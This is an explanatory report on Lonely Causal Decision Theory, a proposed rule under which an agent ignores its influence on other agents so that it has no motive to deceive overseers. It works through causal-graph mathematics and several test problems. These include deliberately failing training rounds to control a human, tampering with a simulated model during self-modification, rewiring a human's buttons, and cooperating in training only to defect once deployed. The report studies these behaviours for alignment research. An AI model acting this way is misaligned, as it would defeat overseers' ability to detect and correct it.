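# Coherent world models for decision theories that ignore influence on other agents

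## Background: planning with a causal graph and leaving other agents out

A decision theory is a rule for choosing an action, given what an agent believes about the world and what it wants. Most decision theories count every foreseeable consequence of an action, including how other people will respond. A few leave those responses out. The main example is Lonely Causal Decision Theory (LCDT). An agent following LCDT chooses as if its actions could not change other agents' decisions or its own later ones. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed it in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) as a way to produce AI systems that have no reason to deceive their human supervisors.

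People respond to what others say and do, and an AI system capable enough to be useful will have learned this. An LCDT agent keeps that knowledge but, oddly, chooses its actions using a model of the world in which it has no influence on others. Critics have called that model incoherent, and the two proposers responded differently.

### How an agent plans with a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram of variables, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. It has no cycles, so no variable can be among its own causes. Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of its direct causes. Some variables stand for facts of nature, such as the weather. Others, called decision nodes, have values that an agent chooses. The planning agent has at least one decision node, and the people around it have their own.

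Suppose a delivery robot stands at a door with a parcel. The robot's causal graph has three variables: whether the robot rings the bell (its decision node), whether the resident opens the door (the resident's decision node), and whether the parcel ends up indoors. One arrow runs from the bell to the door and another from the door to the parcel. The resident opens the door with probability 0.9 if the bell rings and 0.2 if it does not, and the parcel goes indoors exactly when the door opens.

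To compare its options, the robot treats each one as an intervention, written do(a). It sets its own decision node to a value, overriding the node's usual causes, and then works forward along the arrows. This differs from observing the same event. A passer-by who hears the bell may conclude that somebody instructed the robot to ring it, because the instruction is a cause of the ringing. The robot doesn't draw this conclusion when it considers ringing as an intervention, because only variables downstream of the bell can change.

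The robot also needs a utility for each outcome, which is a number that measures how good the outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a parcel indoors has a utility of 10 and ringing subtracts 1, then ringing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and staying silent has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Causal decision theory (CDT) selects the action whose intervention has the highest expected utility, so a CDT robot rings.

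If we delete the arrow from the bell to the door, the resident opens with the same fixed probability whether or not the robot rings. Ringing then lowers the robot's utility by 1 and has no benefit, so the robot stays silent. LCDT deletes arrows like this wherever a path leads from the agent's choice to another decision node, then applies CDT to the remaining graph. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that such an agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". To explain why anyone would accept this limitation, we have to start with deception.

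### Deception and myopia

An AI system gains from misleading its overseer only if doing so changes what the overseer decides to approve, release or leave uncorrected. *Deceptive Alignment*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, describes how a trained system could come to have a motive to deceive. Training adjusts a system according to its score on some objective. A system that pursues an objective of its own, and has a good enough model of its situation, might learn that training will modify it whenever it scores poorly. It would then have a reason to score well until training ends, whatever it would do afterwards.

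Shimi and Hubinger reduce this incentive to a small problem called Iterated Imitation, in which an agent tries to match a human's action in each of n rounds. In the first n − 1 rounds, the agent knows what the human will do, and each match earns 1. A match in the final round earns 2n. If the agent has missed every earlier round, the human copies the agent's last action and a match is certain; otherwise the human acts at random and the agent has an even chance of matching. With ten rounds, an agent that matches whenever it can has an expected reward of 9 + 10 = 19, while an agent that fails the first nine on purpose gets 20. CDT therefore recommends failing those nine rounds, because doing so gives the agent control over the human's later decision.

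Shimi and Hubinger doubt that anyone can directly forbid deception and permit everything else. No satisfactory definition of deception exists, and one precise enough to catch every manipulative strategy would come close to solving the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims. Even a good definition might be hard to enforce. In their example, an AI painter may find a picture to plagiarise more easily than its overseers can establish the plagiarism. They propose to overapproximate instead, by looking for a broader property that excludes deception along with some harmless behaviour.

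They chose myopia, in a sense they trace to Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019). A myopic system does the obviously best thing now and does not bide its time. Since deception usually means giving something up now for a later gain, a system that never makes that trade should have little reason to deceive.

The simplest way to make this exact is to have the agent care about the present step and give no weight to anything after it. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, showed why that is not enough. They imagine an environment with a single button. Pressing it earns 1 now and costs 10 at the next step, so an agent that refrains is sacrificing present reward for future reward, as a deceptive system does. A myopic agent should press. Yet there are at least two lines of reasoning by which an agent that cares only about the present step would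 still refrain:

- The agents at successive steps reason alike, and each of them knows it. An agent can therefore take its own restraint as a sign that its predecessor also held back. On this reasoning restraint gives up 1 and avoids a loss of 10, a net gain of 9 within the present step.
- In a variant, a press costs 10 to every agent located after step 1,000. An agent unsure of the current step may be one of those who pay. If it puts more than a 10% probability on being past step 1,000, pressing has a negative expected value for it here and now.

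The second case also applies to a system that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use. Such a system might behave deceptively without caring about the future at all.

LCDT lets an agent plan any distance ahead and removes only the consequences that run through agents' decisions. One commenter objected that "myopia" is a misleading name for this, since the agent still plans for its future impact on everything else, and "selective myopia" and "agent myopia" came up in the discussion as alternatives. The objection is fair, because an LCDT agent can pursue a project lasting decades if no agent is on the causal path between its action and the result.

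Limits on planning over time have remained a separate line of research. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) combined short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted reward in a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), and reported that it prevented forms of multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning produced in their test environments. MONA limits what training encourages across steps, whereas LCDT is a rule for choosing an action.

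### The origin of LCDT and its intended use

LCDT grew out of Xu and Hubinger's earlier sketch of a "dumb decision theory", which deliberately limited an agent's reasoning. Agents using it would never cooperate with copies of themselves, never honour bargains reached only by reasoning about one another, and never rewrite themselves to follow a different theory. CDT came close but failed the last requirement, because a CDT agent can foresee situations in which agents of another type do better, and will turn itself into one of them. Shimi and Hubinger first worked on the same puzzles, such as Newcomb's Problem, in which an agent faces an accurate predictor of its own choice. They found that these puzzles obscured the trade-off between safety and usefulness, so they moved to small problems modelled on the training of AI systems, such as Iterated Imitation. They had meant to publish a family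 of myopic decision theories, but LCDT did so much better than the variants that it became the centre of the proposal. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger later called it a proof of concept.

In the discussion that followed the LCDT proposal, Hubinger said the aim was an agent that misbehaves in deployment if and only if it misbehaves in training. Developers could then correct the misbehavior they saw in training, without wondering whether the agent was faking good behavior. The proposers never claimed that an LCDT agent would be well behaved.

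Such an agent has no reason to ring a doorbell, which raises the question of what to use it for. Shimi and Hubinger propose using it to imitate other systems, and the one they most want it to imitate is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Pace, in *Humans Consulting HCH*, credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Imagine a person, Hugh, who answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Hugh can therefore put part of a hard question to a simulated Hugh, who can put part of that to another, and so on without end. Nobody can build HCH as described, but it serves as an idealisation of what a person would conclude with unlimited help from copies of himself.

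Imitation suits LCDT because an agent can imitate someone without influencing anyone. In the simplest version, a human takes action *a* with probability ¼ and action *b* with probability ¾, and the agent earns 1 for choosing the same action. The best choice is *b*, with an expected utility of ¾. No arrow runs from the agent's choice to the human's, so LCDT has nothing to delete and agrees with CDT. The same would be true of an agent that imitates HCH, which is a far more capable model than the human in this example. It is harder to say whether the agent can work out what HCH would do without running something that itself counts as an agent.

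### Five tests of coherence

The dispute about coherence began in the comments on the LCDT proposal, where participants used the word in different senses. Joe Collman objected that the agent's altered model has no clear mapping back to a distribution over real worlds, because different parts of it can assume different probabilities for the same fact. Another commenter, who works on agents that plan with deliberately altered causal models, found such models weird but would not call them incoherent, because they never crash and always give every action a score. Collman agreed that the models are coherent in their own terms but still worried about the quality of their answers. He had also noticed that two versions of the original diagram that are equivalent in the real world can lead to different conclusions once the agent has cut the links.

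The proposers disagreed about whether the cuts create an incoherence. Shimi thought they did not, because the model the agent uses to decide lacks the knowledge that would show the cuts to be false. Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence, arguing that it appears only at decision time and does not interfere with learning. Another participant replied that any agent able to construct a causal model could use the same reasoning to work out that the missing links should be there.

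These people are partly disagreeing and partly answering different questions, so this report uses three terms to keep the questions apart. The full model is the agent's best causal model of the world, including its influence on other agents. An LCDT agent chooses using the cut model, which leaves out that influence. To predict other agents' behaviour in the cut model, the agent uses an own-action forecast, which is a fixed set of probabilities for its own possible actions. For instance, if the robot at the door forecasts an even chance that it will ring, its cut model has the resident opening the door with probability 0.55 whether or not the robot rings.

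The five tests below are this report's own way of sorting the senses in which people have called LCDT's model coherent or incoherent. No participant drew up such a list.

1. Computability: the model gives a probability to every outcome of every action open to the agent.
2. Possibility: the model gives no probability to combinations of facts that cannot occur together.
3. Invariance: two diagrams that are equivalent descriptions of the world before the cut still agree in their predictions after it.
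4. Calibration: the own-action forecast matches what the agent then does.
5. Agreement: the predictions that the agent uses in choosing match what it otherwise believes would follow from each action.

Computability and possibility are properties of a single model, so an outsider could check them without knowing anything else about the agent. Checking invariance requires a second diagram for comparison. Calibration depends on how the agent behaves, and agreement depends on the rest of its beliefs, so either can change even if the cut model stays the same.

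## What a causal graph makes an agent believe about its actions

When an agent plans with a causal graph, the graph and the probability rules for its variables determine what the agent expects to follow from each available action. Different predictions depend on the same rules, so the agent cannot change one prediction without changing others.

### Factorisation and intervention

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the values of the variables in a graph, and paᵢ for the values of the direct causes, or "parents", of the i-th variable. The rule for each variable is its conditional distribution, P(xᵢ | paᵢ). The probability of a complete state of the world is the product of these factors:

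P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

For the delivery robot, the joint distribution is P(bell) × P(door | bell) × P(parcel | door). If the robot rings half the time, the probability that it rings, the resident opens and the parcel ends up indoors is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45. Three yes-or-no variables have eight joint states, so an arbitrary distribution over them takes seven numbers to specify. The robot's distribution takes only five, because its graph has no arrow from the bell to the parcel. Once we know whether the door opened, also knowing whether the bell rang doesn't help us predict where the parcel is. This assumption generalizes to the Causal Markov Condition, under which each variable is independent, given its parents, of everything that is not downstream of it.

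To predict the result of an intervention do(a), we remove the factor for the action variable A and put the value a wherever A appears among another variable's parents. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define the operation in this way. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add explicitly that states in which A has some other value get probability 0. The result is the truncated factorisation:

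P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(a)) = the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except A, if A = a in that state; otherwise 0

In an interventional distribution, the variable that we set takes its set value with certainty, and every other variable keeps the conditional distribution it had before the intervention. The second condition is called modularity. Because of it, a robot that expects the resident to answer a ringing bell with probability 0.9 must use that probability whether the bell rings because of the robot's own choice, a passer-by or a short circuit.

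Modularity can fail when the method used to set a variable has side effects. For example, a robot that sets off the bell by kicking the door may also frighten the resident. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, therefore defines an intervention as a cause from outside the model that acts directly on the chosen variable and nothing else in it. This cause is also independent of the variable's usual causes.

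Stern borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which every mechanism is deterministic. If a court orders an execution, a captain signals to two executioners. Each of them fires exactly when the captain signals, and either shot kills the prisoner. Someone who sees the first executioner fire can infer the court order, the signal and the second shot. Suppose instead that the court gave no order and we intervene to make the first executioner fire. The prisoner dies, but the captain gives no signal and the second executioner does not fire, because the intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the other three unchanged.

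### The smoking lesion

Decision theorists use a fictional medical case to show how much observing an action can differ from taking it. In this case, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking does not cause cancer. Half the population has the lesion. People with it smoke with probability 0.8 and people without it with probability 0.2. The lesion raises the probability of cancer from 0.1 to 0.9.

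Half the population smokes, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Among smokers, the proportion with the lesion is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Therefore

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

To calculate the effect of making someone smoke, we remove the factor P(smoke | lesion). The lesion keeps its original probability of 0.5, so

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

| Act | Cancer, if we observe the act | Cancer, if we set the act |
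|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Not smoking | 0.26 | 0.5 |

Give smoking a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10. CDT uses the right-hand column, which gives smoking an expected utility of −4 and abstaining −5, so it recommends smoking. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, treats the agent's act as evidence and uses the middle column, which gives smoking −6.4 and abstaining −2.6, so it recommends abstaining. Everitt and colleagues trace the disagreement to a single term. The evidential theory weights each hidden state s by P(s | a), while CDT weights it by P(s). They prefer an example with a parasite that makes its hosts want to pet cats, because everybody now knows that smoking causes cancer.

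Hausman (2010), in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, says that conditioning takes the probability distribution as given, while intervening changes it. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that post-intervention probabilities can count as a kind of conditional probability. The two descriptions are compatible if we give the intervention its own variable, as Stern does. This variable has an arrow only to smoking, and its values are "make the person smoke", "make the person abstain" and "leave things alone". Conditioning on "make the person smoke" gives a cancer probability of 0.5, while conditioning on both "leave things alone" and smoking gives 0.74.

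### Whether one's own act is an intervention

A doctor who randomly assigns people to smoke is clearly intervening, but a person deciding whether to smoke may not be, since the lesion might cause smoking by influencing that decision. Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theorists is about whether such a decision counts as an intervention. On their account, both camps can use the same formula for expected utility, but they disagree about whether to condition on the event of smoking or on an action that brings it about. The right choice then depends on what the agent believes about the causes of its own decision.

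Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extended this proposal to agents who consult crystal balls or meet time travellers. According to Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, Hitchcock's and Stern's theories depart from orthodox CDT only when an agent has foreknowledge, meaning a belief about the future that the future event itself has caused. In Gallow's example, a boy and his sister each have a wrapped present, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. The boy may put a sticker on either present, and a reliable oracle tells him that the one he will mark contains the toy. Setting his act to marking his own present and then conditioning on the oracle's report makes it certain that the toy is his, although a sticker cannot affect what is in the box. Gallow holds the contents fixed when comparing the acts, so the sticker makes no difference to who gets the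 toy.

Stern accepts the framework but denies that every decision is an intervention. He uses Newcomb's Problem, in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. If the predictor is right in every possible circumstance, no outside cause can set the agent's act independently of the prediction, because such a cause could make the prediction wrong. The agent therefore cannot intervene, but Stern argues that it still has a decision to make because it does not know what it will do. He draws the same conclusion for a predictor that is 95% accurate and whose errors have no further cause. In that case, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $950,000, while taking both has an expected value of $51,000.

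An agent might also be unsure whether it is intervening. It could then average the causal and evidential calculations, weighted by its confidence that it is. Under this rule, the agent in the 95% case should take both boxes only if it is about 99.9% sure that it is intervening. Stern rejects the rule, using the example of a girl who wants to colour her skin yellow for Halloween. She knows that iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, and that it has no influence on her intention. But she suspects that an obsession with Halloween influences that intention, so she isn't certain that she is intervening. Under the averaging rule, she would then count fatigue as a reason against the costume. Stern's own rule evaluates the intention to act, so only correlations with the intention's actual causes can matter.

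*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (Schwarz 2017) gives a more sceptical response. A robot whose programming fully determines its choices still has choices to make, but no outside cause can serve as the intervention. Where there is an outside cause, it may be something the agent does not control, such as random electrical fluctuations in its muscles. Schwarz concludes that causal models are useful in decision theory but the concept of an intervention is redundant. The agent only needs to divide the possibilities according to what its act cannot affect, and work out the value of each act within each possibility.

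*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) starts from decision graphs in which no arrow enters an act, which are the graphs Pearl obtains by intervening. Spohn then adds the agent's decision as a separate variable that causes the act. If the decision also influences the prediction in Newcomb's Problem, the agent should take one box, and Spohn counts this as a causal recommendation. He makes the same point about smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, abstaining does not help. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person will not want to smoke and so won't.

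These writers are all arguing about causes of the act. LCDT removes arrows that lead out of the act, which none of them proposes. It then applies CDT, so it treats the agent's own act as an intervention, as do the examples below.

### The three rules of do-calculus

Truncated factorisation requires the conditional probabilities. Pearl derived three rules from it, known as the do-calculus, that depend only on the graph's arrows. They show when we may add or drop an observation or an action, or exchange one for the other, without changing a prediction.

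The rules use a graphical test called d-separation. A path is any chain of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on a path is a collider if both of its arrows on that path point into it. A path is closed if we condition on one of its non-colliders, or if it contains a collider and we condition on neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. A set of variables d-separates Y from Z if conditioning on the set closes every path between them. Y and Z are then independent given that set in every distribution that factorises over the graph. Stern cites proofs by Geiger and Pearl and by Verma that the test finds all the independences that follow from the Causal Markov Condition.

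Let X, Y, Z and W be separate sets of variables, where X and W may be empty.

1. Adding or dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete every arrow into X. In words, seeing Z adds nothing to the prediction if no open path connects it to Y.

2. Exchanging an action and an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete every arrow into X and every arrow out of Z. In words, setting Z and seeing Z support the same prediction if Z's own effects provide the only open connection to Y.

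3. Adding or dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete every arrow into X and every arrow into those members of Z that have no member of W downstream of them. (We check what is downstream in the graph without the arrows into X.) In words, setting Z makes no difference to the prediction if no open path remains once we have cut Z off from its usual causes. The exception for members of Z upstream of W is there because observing an effect of Z can carry information about Z's causes.

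The smoking lesion illustrates all three rules. If we already know that someone has the lesion, rule 1 lets us drop the observation that they smoke, because knowing about the lesion closes the only path between smoking and cancer. The probability of cancer is 0.9 either way. Rule 2 also applies, so making the person smoke gives the same prediction as seeing them smoke. If we don't know whether they have the lesion, the path stays open, so rule 2 does not apply and the two predictions can differ. Here the probability of cancer is 0.74 if we see the person smoke and 0.5 if we make them smoke. The 0.5 follows from rule 3, because no path links smoking to cancer once we delete the arrow from the lesion to smoking, so P(cancer | do(smoke)) equals P(cancer).

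When a graphical condition fails, the two sides of the equation may still coincide for particular numbers. The graph alone no longer guarantees it.

### From a causal model to a joint belief

Rule 2 connects an agent's beliefs about interventions with its ordinary conditional beliefs. Let a be one of the agent's acts and w any state of the rest of the world. With nothing else set or observed, P(w | a) = P(w | do(a)) if no open path links the act to w after we delete the arrows out of the act. An agent whose decision node has no incoming arrows always meets this condition, because the deletion leaves the node with no connections at all. The agent's joint belief is then

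P(a, w) = P(a) × P(w | do(a)).

The first factor is the agent's probability for its own act, and philosophers disagree about whether a deliberating agent may have one. The causal model supplies the second factor. Together, the two factors determine the agent's probability for each combination of act and outcome. If the robot at the door expects to ring with probability 0.5, it must give probability 0.45 to ringing and seeing the door open, and 0.1 to staying silent and seeing it open, so its overall probability that the door opens is 0.55.

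Much the same holds if the decision node has incoming arrows and the agent has observed all the variables they come from. If o denotes those observations, rule 2 gives P(w | a, o) = P(w | do(a), o). So if an agent's conditional beliefs differ from its interventional ones, either it suspects an unobserved common cause of its act and the world, or it does not fully believe its own causal model.

An agent can form conditional beliefs of this kind only about acts to which it gives positive probability, so Everitt and colleagues' model requires every act to have positive probability. Interventional predictions do not require this, because the truncated factorisation leaves out the act's own probability. The robot can predict what would follow from ringing even if it is certain that it will stay silent.

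Stern points out a further complication that arises if the agent is unsure which causal model is correct. In Schwarz's example, an agent is sure that choosing to smoke is an intervention and has no effect on cancer, but it divides its confidence equally between two hypotheses about the probabilities. Choosing to smoke and getting cancer each have probability 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second, and the two events are independent on either hypothesis. Yet if the agent learns that it has chosen to smoke, its confidence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and its probability of cancer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

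Nothing has gone wrong with rule 2 here. If we add a variable for which hypothesis is true, it has arrows to both the choice and the cancer, and the condition for exchanging action and observation visibly fails. The mistake would be to treat 0.82 as a consequence of smoking. Stern avoids it by having the agent calculate the value of an act separately within each causal hypothesis K and then average:

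U(a) = the sum over K of C(K) × V(do(a), K)

Here C(K) is the agent's confidence in hypothesis K, and V(do(a), K) is the value of setting the act to a if K is true. C(K) does not depend on the act, so the probability of cancer in this calculation stays at 0.5 whatever the agent does.

### The kite example

The main example from here on is a simplified version of the kite story Joe Collman used to illustrate his objection to LCDT. An agent either burns a kite or greets its owner, which leaves the kite intact. The owner then decides whether to fly the kite. The owner flies an intact kite with probability 0.8 and cannot fly a burnt one.

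The full model has three variables and two arrows: one from the agent's act to the kite, and one from the kite to the owner's decision. No arrow enters the agent's decision node, and the agent is certain of the model. If p is the agent's probability of greeting the owner, the factorisation gives:

| Agent's act | Kite | Owner | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets | Survives | Flies it | 0.8p |
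| Greets | Survives | Does not fly it | 0.2p |
| Burns | Burnt | Does not fly it | 1 − p |

The other five combinations have probability 0, including every one in which the owner flies a burnt kite. Rule 2 applies, so P(fly | burn) = P(fly | do(burn)) = 0, provided the agent gives burning positive probability. Likewise, P(fly | greet) = P(fly | do(greet)) = 0.8.

To predict the owner's decision without taking its own act into account, the agent would have to drop do(burn) from P(fly | do(burn)), which only rule 3 could justify. No arrows enter the act, so rule 3 deletes none, and its condition fails because the path from the act through the kite to the owner remains open. Dropping do(burn) would be a mistake because P(fly) is 0.8p and P(fly | do(burn)) is 0, which are equal only if the agent is certain to burn the kite.

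If the arrow from the kite to the owner were missing, no path would link the act to the owner's decision. P(fly | do(burn)), P(fly | do(greet)) and P(fly) would then all be equal by Rule 3. But an agent with that graph would have to assign flying the same probability whether the kite survived or burnt, so it could not keep both the 0.8 for a surviving kite and the 0 for a burnt one.

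## How LCDT cuts the graph and chooses

In the kite example, the agent's act affects the kite, and the kite affects the owner's decision. LCDT removes the second effect before comparing the agent's options. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* gives the rule in one sentence, but following it takes several steps.

### The procedure

1. Take the full model, in which an agent tag marks every decision node as some agent's decision. (Shimi and Hubinger assume that the description of each problem supplies the tags.)
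2. Find every path that runs forward along the arrows from the agent's present decision to another decision node. The agent's own later decisions count as other decision nodes.
3. Delete the last arrow of each path.
4. Give each node that has lost an arrow a new probability rule, by averaging its behaviour in the full model over the own-action forecast.
5. Calculate the expected utility of each do(a) in the resulting cut model, and choose the act with the highest, as CDT would.

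Step 4 is necessary because the node's old rule refers to causes that it no longer has. Let D be a node that has lost an arrow, and let u stand for the values of any direct causes it keeps, which are the ones the agent's act cannot affect. Write P for probabilities in the full model, Q for probabilities in the cut model, and F(a′) for the forecast probability that the agent takes act a′. The new rule is

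Q(d | u) = the sum over a′ of F(a′) × P(d | do(a′), u)

The sum covers every act open to the agent, so the result is the same whichever act the agent is evaluating.

In the kite example, the only path from the act to another decision node runs through the kite to the owner. LCDT deletes the arrow from the kite to the owner. If the agent forecasts a 0.9 probability of greeting the owner, then Q(fly) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, whichever act it is considering. The arrow from the act to the kite remains, so the agent still expects burning to destroy the kite. In general, an LCDT agent keeps its influence on everything between it and the next agent. One commenter on the proposal contrasted this with counterfactual oracles, question-answering systems scored only on answers that nobody reads. These arguably break the first link in the chain leading to a human decision, rather than the last link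 as LCDT does.

The same commenter suggested another way to make the edit, which he found easier to picture. It keeps the arrows into the owner's decision and deletes the arrows out of it. A new node with fixed probabilities then replaces the decision as a cause of whatever happens next.

The rule's wording leaves unclear whether LCDT also cuts arrows between other agents. Suppose the delivery robot rings, the resident decides whether to open the door, and a housemate comes to fetch the parcel if and only if the door opens. The path from the robot to the housemate runs through the resident and ends with the arrow from the resident to the housemate. Read literally, step 3 deletes both that arrow and the one from the bell to the resident. With an even forecast, the housemate then comes with probability 0.55 whether or not the door has opened. A narrower cut would delete only the first arrow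 into a decision node on each path. Both people's decisions would still be independent of the robot's act, but the housemate would still respond to the door. The results below depend only on the decisions being independent of the robot's act, so they hold on either reading.

### What the agent keeps, and when the forecast matters

LCDT makes these cuts only when the agent is choosing. The agent can still use the full model to learn, so if it burns the kite and the owner storms off, it can record the reaction and improve its estimate of how people respond when their property is burned. Shimi and Hubinger count this in LCDT's favour, because a system that could not learn how it affects people would compete poorly with one that could. The commenter quoted above calls the cut model a "planning world". The agent copies its accurate model, deliberately makes the copy worse at predicting later decisions,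 and then carries out in the real world whatever act scores best in the copy.

LCDT's proposers do not explain how to compute the own-action forecast, but they say it makes no difference to the agent's choices in their test problems. They say it can affect a choice only if both the agent and another agent downstream of its act can influence the same later variable, with the first agent's influence running along a path that contains no other agent.

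We can meet both conditions by adding a variable to the kite example. Suppose the kite makes a noise if it is intact and the owner flies it. The agent can affect the noise through the kite without influencing the owner, and the owner's decision also affects it. The noise has a utility of −10 for the agent, and burning the kite has a utility of −3. If p is the forecast probability of greeting, the cut model gives greeting an expected utility of −10 × 0.8p = −8p and burning an expected utility of −3. An LCDT agent therefore burns the kite if p is above 3/8 and greets the owner if p is below 3/8. A CDT agent compares −8 with −3 and burns the kite without needing a forecast.

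This structure also allows an LCDT agent to interfere with the effects of other people's decisions. A commenter imagined a human choosing between two buttons while the agent rewires them so that each has the other's effect. The agent assumes that it cannot change which button the human presses, but it can still predict the choice and change the result. One of the proposers replied that this looked more like open defection than deception, and the two agreed that the agent would have no reason to spend effort hiding the wiring. The commenter still worried that after developers had trained away every case they noticed, the cases they missed would remain.

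### Imitation and Iterated Imitation

In Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, the utilities represent what the agent itself wants, which may differ from the reward it receives in training. Some problems test whether the agent can still do useful work, and others test whether it avoids deception.

The simplest capability test is Imitation, the earlier example of a human who picks *a* with probability 1/4 and *b* with probability 3/4. Steps 2 to 4 change nothing there, so LCDT picks *b*, as CDT does. The same holds for Argmax HCH, which replaces the human with HCH.

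In Iterated Imitation, the final human copies an agent that has missed every earlier round. Missing on purpose gained 1 over matching with ten rounds, and the gain is the same for any number of rounds n, since missing earns 2n and matching earns an expected (n − 1) + ½ × 2n = 2n − 1. Evidential decision theory and CDT both recommend missing.

In each early round, an LCDT agent deletes the arrow from its present act to the final human, along with any arrows that carry its influence to its own later decisions and to other humans. In the cut model, the later rounds have an expected value V that doesn't depend on what the agent does now. Matching has an expected utility of 1 + V and missing has V, so the agent matches. By the final round it has matched every time, the human acts at random, and either choice is worth n.

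The agent still cares about the 2n at the end. It forgoes the extra 1 because it has the myopia the proposers wanted and ignores the effect of its early misses on the final human.

### Approval-Direction and the cost of the cut

Approval-Direction is a model of an AI system that tries to do whatever its overseer would approve of. The agent chooses between two actions, one of which is the wanted action. In one version of the problem, a program compares the agent's output with the wanted action and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the other, a human looks at the output and gives the same scores. CDT chooses the wanted action in both versions.

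LCDT has nothing to cut in the first version. In the second, it deletes the arrow from the agent's output to the human. If the agent forecasts a 0.7 probability of choosing the wanted action, the human in its cut model approves with probability 0.7 regardless of what it does:

| Agent's action | CDT, both versions | LCDT, program scores | LCDT, human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
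| Other | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The agent is therefore indifferent when a human is in the path. A different forecast would change both 0.7s by the same amount, so no forecast could give the agent a reason to choose the right answer, even if it knows which action the human wants. This is also why it cannot ask a person to open a door.

This drawback matters for ordinary machine learning, because people often supply the reward. A commenter considered a reinforcement learner, a system that chooses actions over many steps to maximise total reward. If a human in the environment gives the reward directly, every policy scores equally well in the cut model, so the reward cannot guide the agent. If a sensor gives the reward and nobody tags the sensor as an agent, LCDT may perform very well. It would also suppress any incentive to manipulate bystanders into helping, if the model tags them as agents.

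### Self-modification

A decision theory that blocks deception is of little use if the agent's first act is to replace that theory. Shimi and Hubinger therefore made versions of several problems in which the agent also controls an earlier node that determines what algorithm it will run when it acts.

In the self-modification versions of Imitation and Approval-Direction, a CDT agent has no reason to modify itself. The self-modification node affects the outcome only through the agent's later action, and an unmodified CDT agent will already choose the best action.

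In argmax HCH, by contrast, the self-modification node can also alter the simulated humans in the agent's internal model of HCH. Suppose the model would give one answer with probability 3/4 and another with probability 1/4. A CDT agent that leaves the model alone has at most a 3/4 chance of matching its answer. If the agent rewrites the model to always give the same answer, it is certain to match. A CDT agent will therefore tamper with the model it is supposed to imitate.

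An LCDT agent at the self-modification node deletes every arrow out of that node, since they all lead to its own later decision or to simulated humans tagged as agents. All the options then have the same expected utility. The proposers assume that the agent will do nothing, because that takes the least effort. They compare this to the indifference discussed in work on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A commenter with a mathematical account of that indifference confirmed the connection.

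Indifference to self-modification is a weaker safeguard than a preference against it. In Imitation, if the cut model gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent's later choice will be *b*, the LCDT agent expects 0.9 × ¾ + 0.1 × ¼ = 0.7 from every possible modification, including a program that always picks *a*. CDT would correctly value that program at ¼. If the program also saved a little electricity, and the agent cared about electricity, LCDT would recommend installing it. The proposers' conclusion therefore holds only if self-modification has no benefit that reaches the agent without passing through a decision node.

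These versions contain a single modification followed by a single action. The commenter who analysed reinforcement learning could not easily see how to extend the diagrams to an agent that makes many decisions over time, because such models usually need many extra nodes.

### (N,M)-Deception

The last problem is a variant of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about a driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next. The agent goes through N training nodes and then M deployment nodes. At each node it either cooperates or defects, without knowing where it is or remembering where it has been. In training, an overseer handles the agent's action. Defecting earns 1 and stops the agent, while cooperating earns nothing and sends it to the next node. In deployment there is no overseer and defecting earns 4. An agent that cooperates at every node gets 0.

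Shimi and Hubinger want the agent to defect every time. A truly aligned system would cooperate, but these payoffs favour defection, and the overseer can catch the bad incentive only if the agent acts on it during training. The payoffs' meaning in a real system is less clear. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests they could represent continued existence, since failing to deceive might lead to a large change in training, or deployment, which has a small probability but a vast benefit.

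It is hard to say exactly what CDT recommends to an agent that does not know its location. The simplest approach is to let the agent settle in advance on a probability p of defecting, which it then uses at every node. With one node of each kind, its expected utility is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × p × 4 = 5p − 4p²

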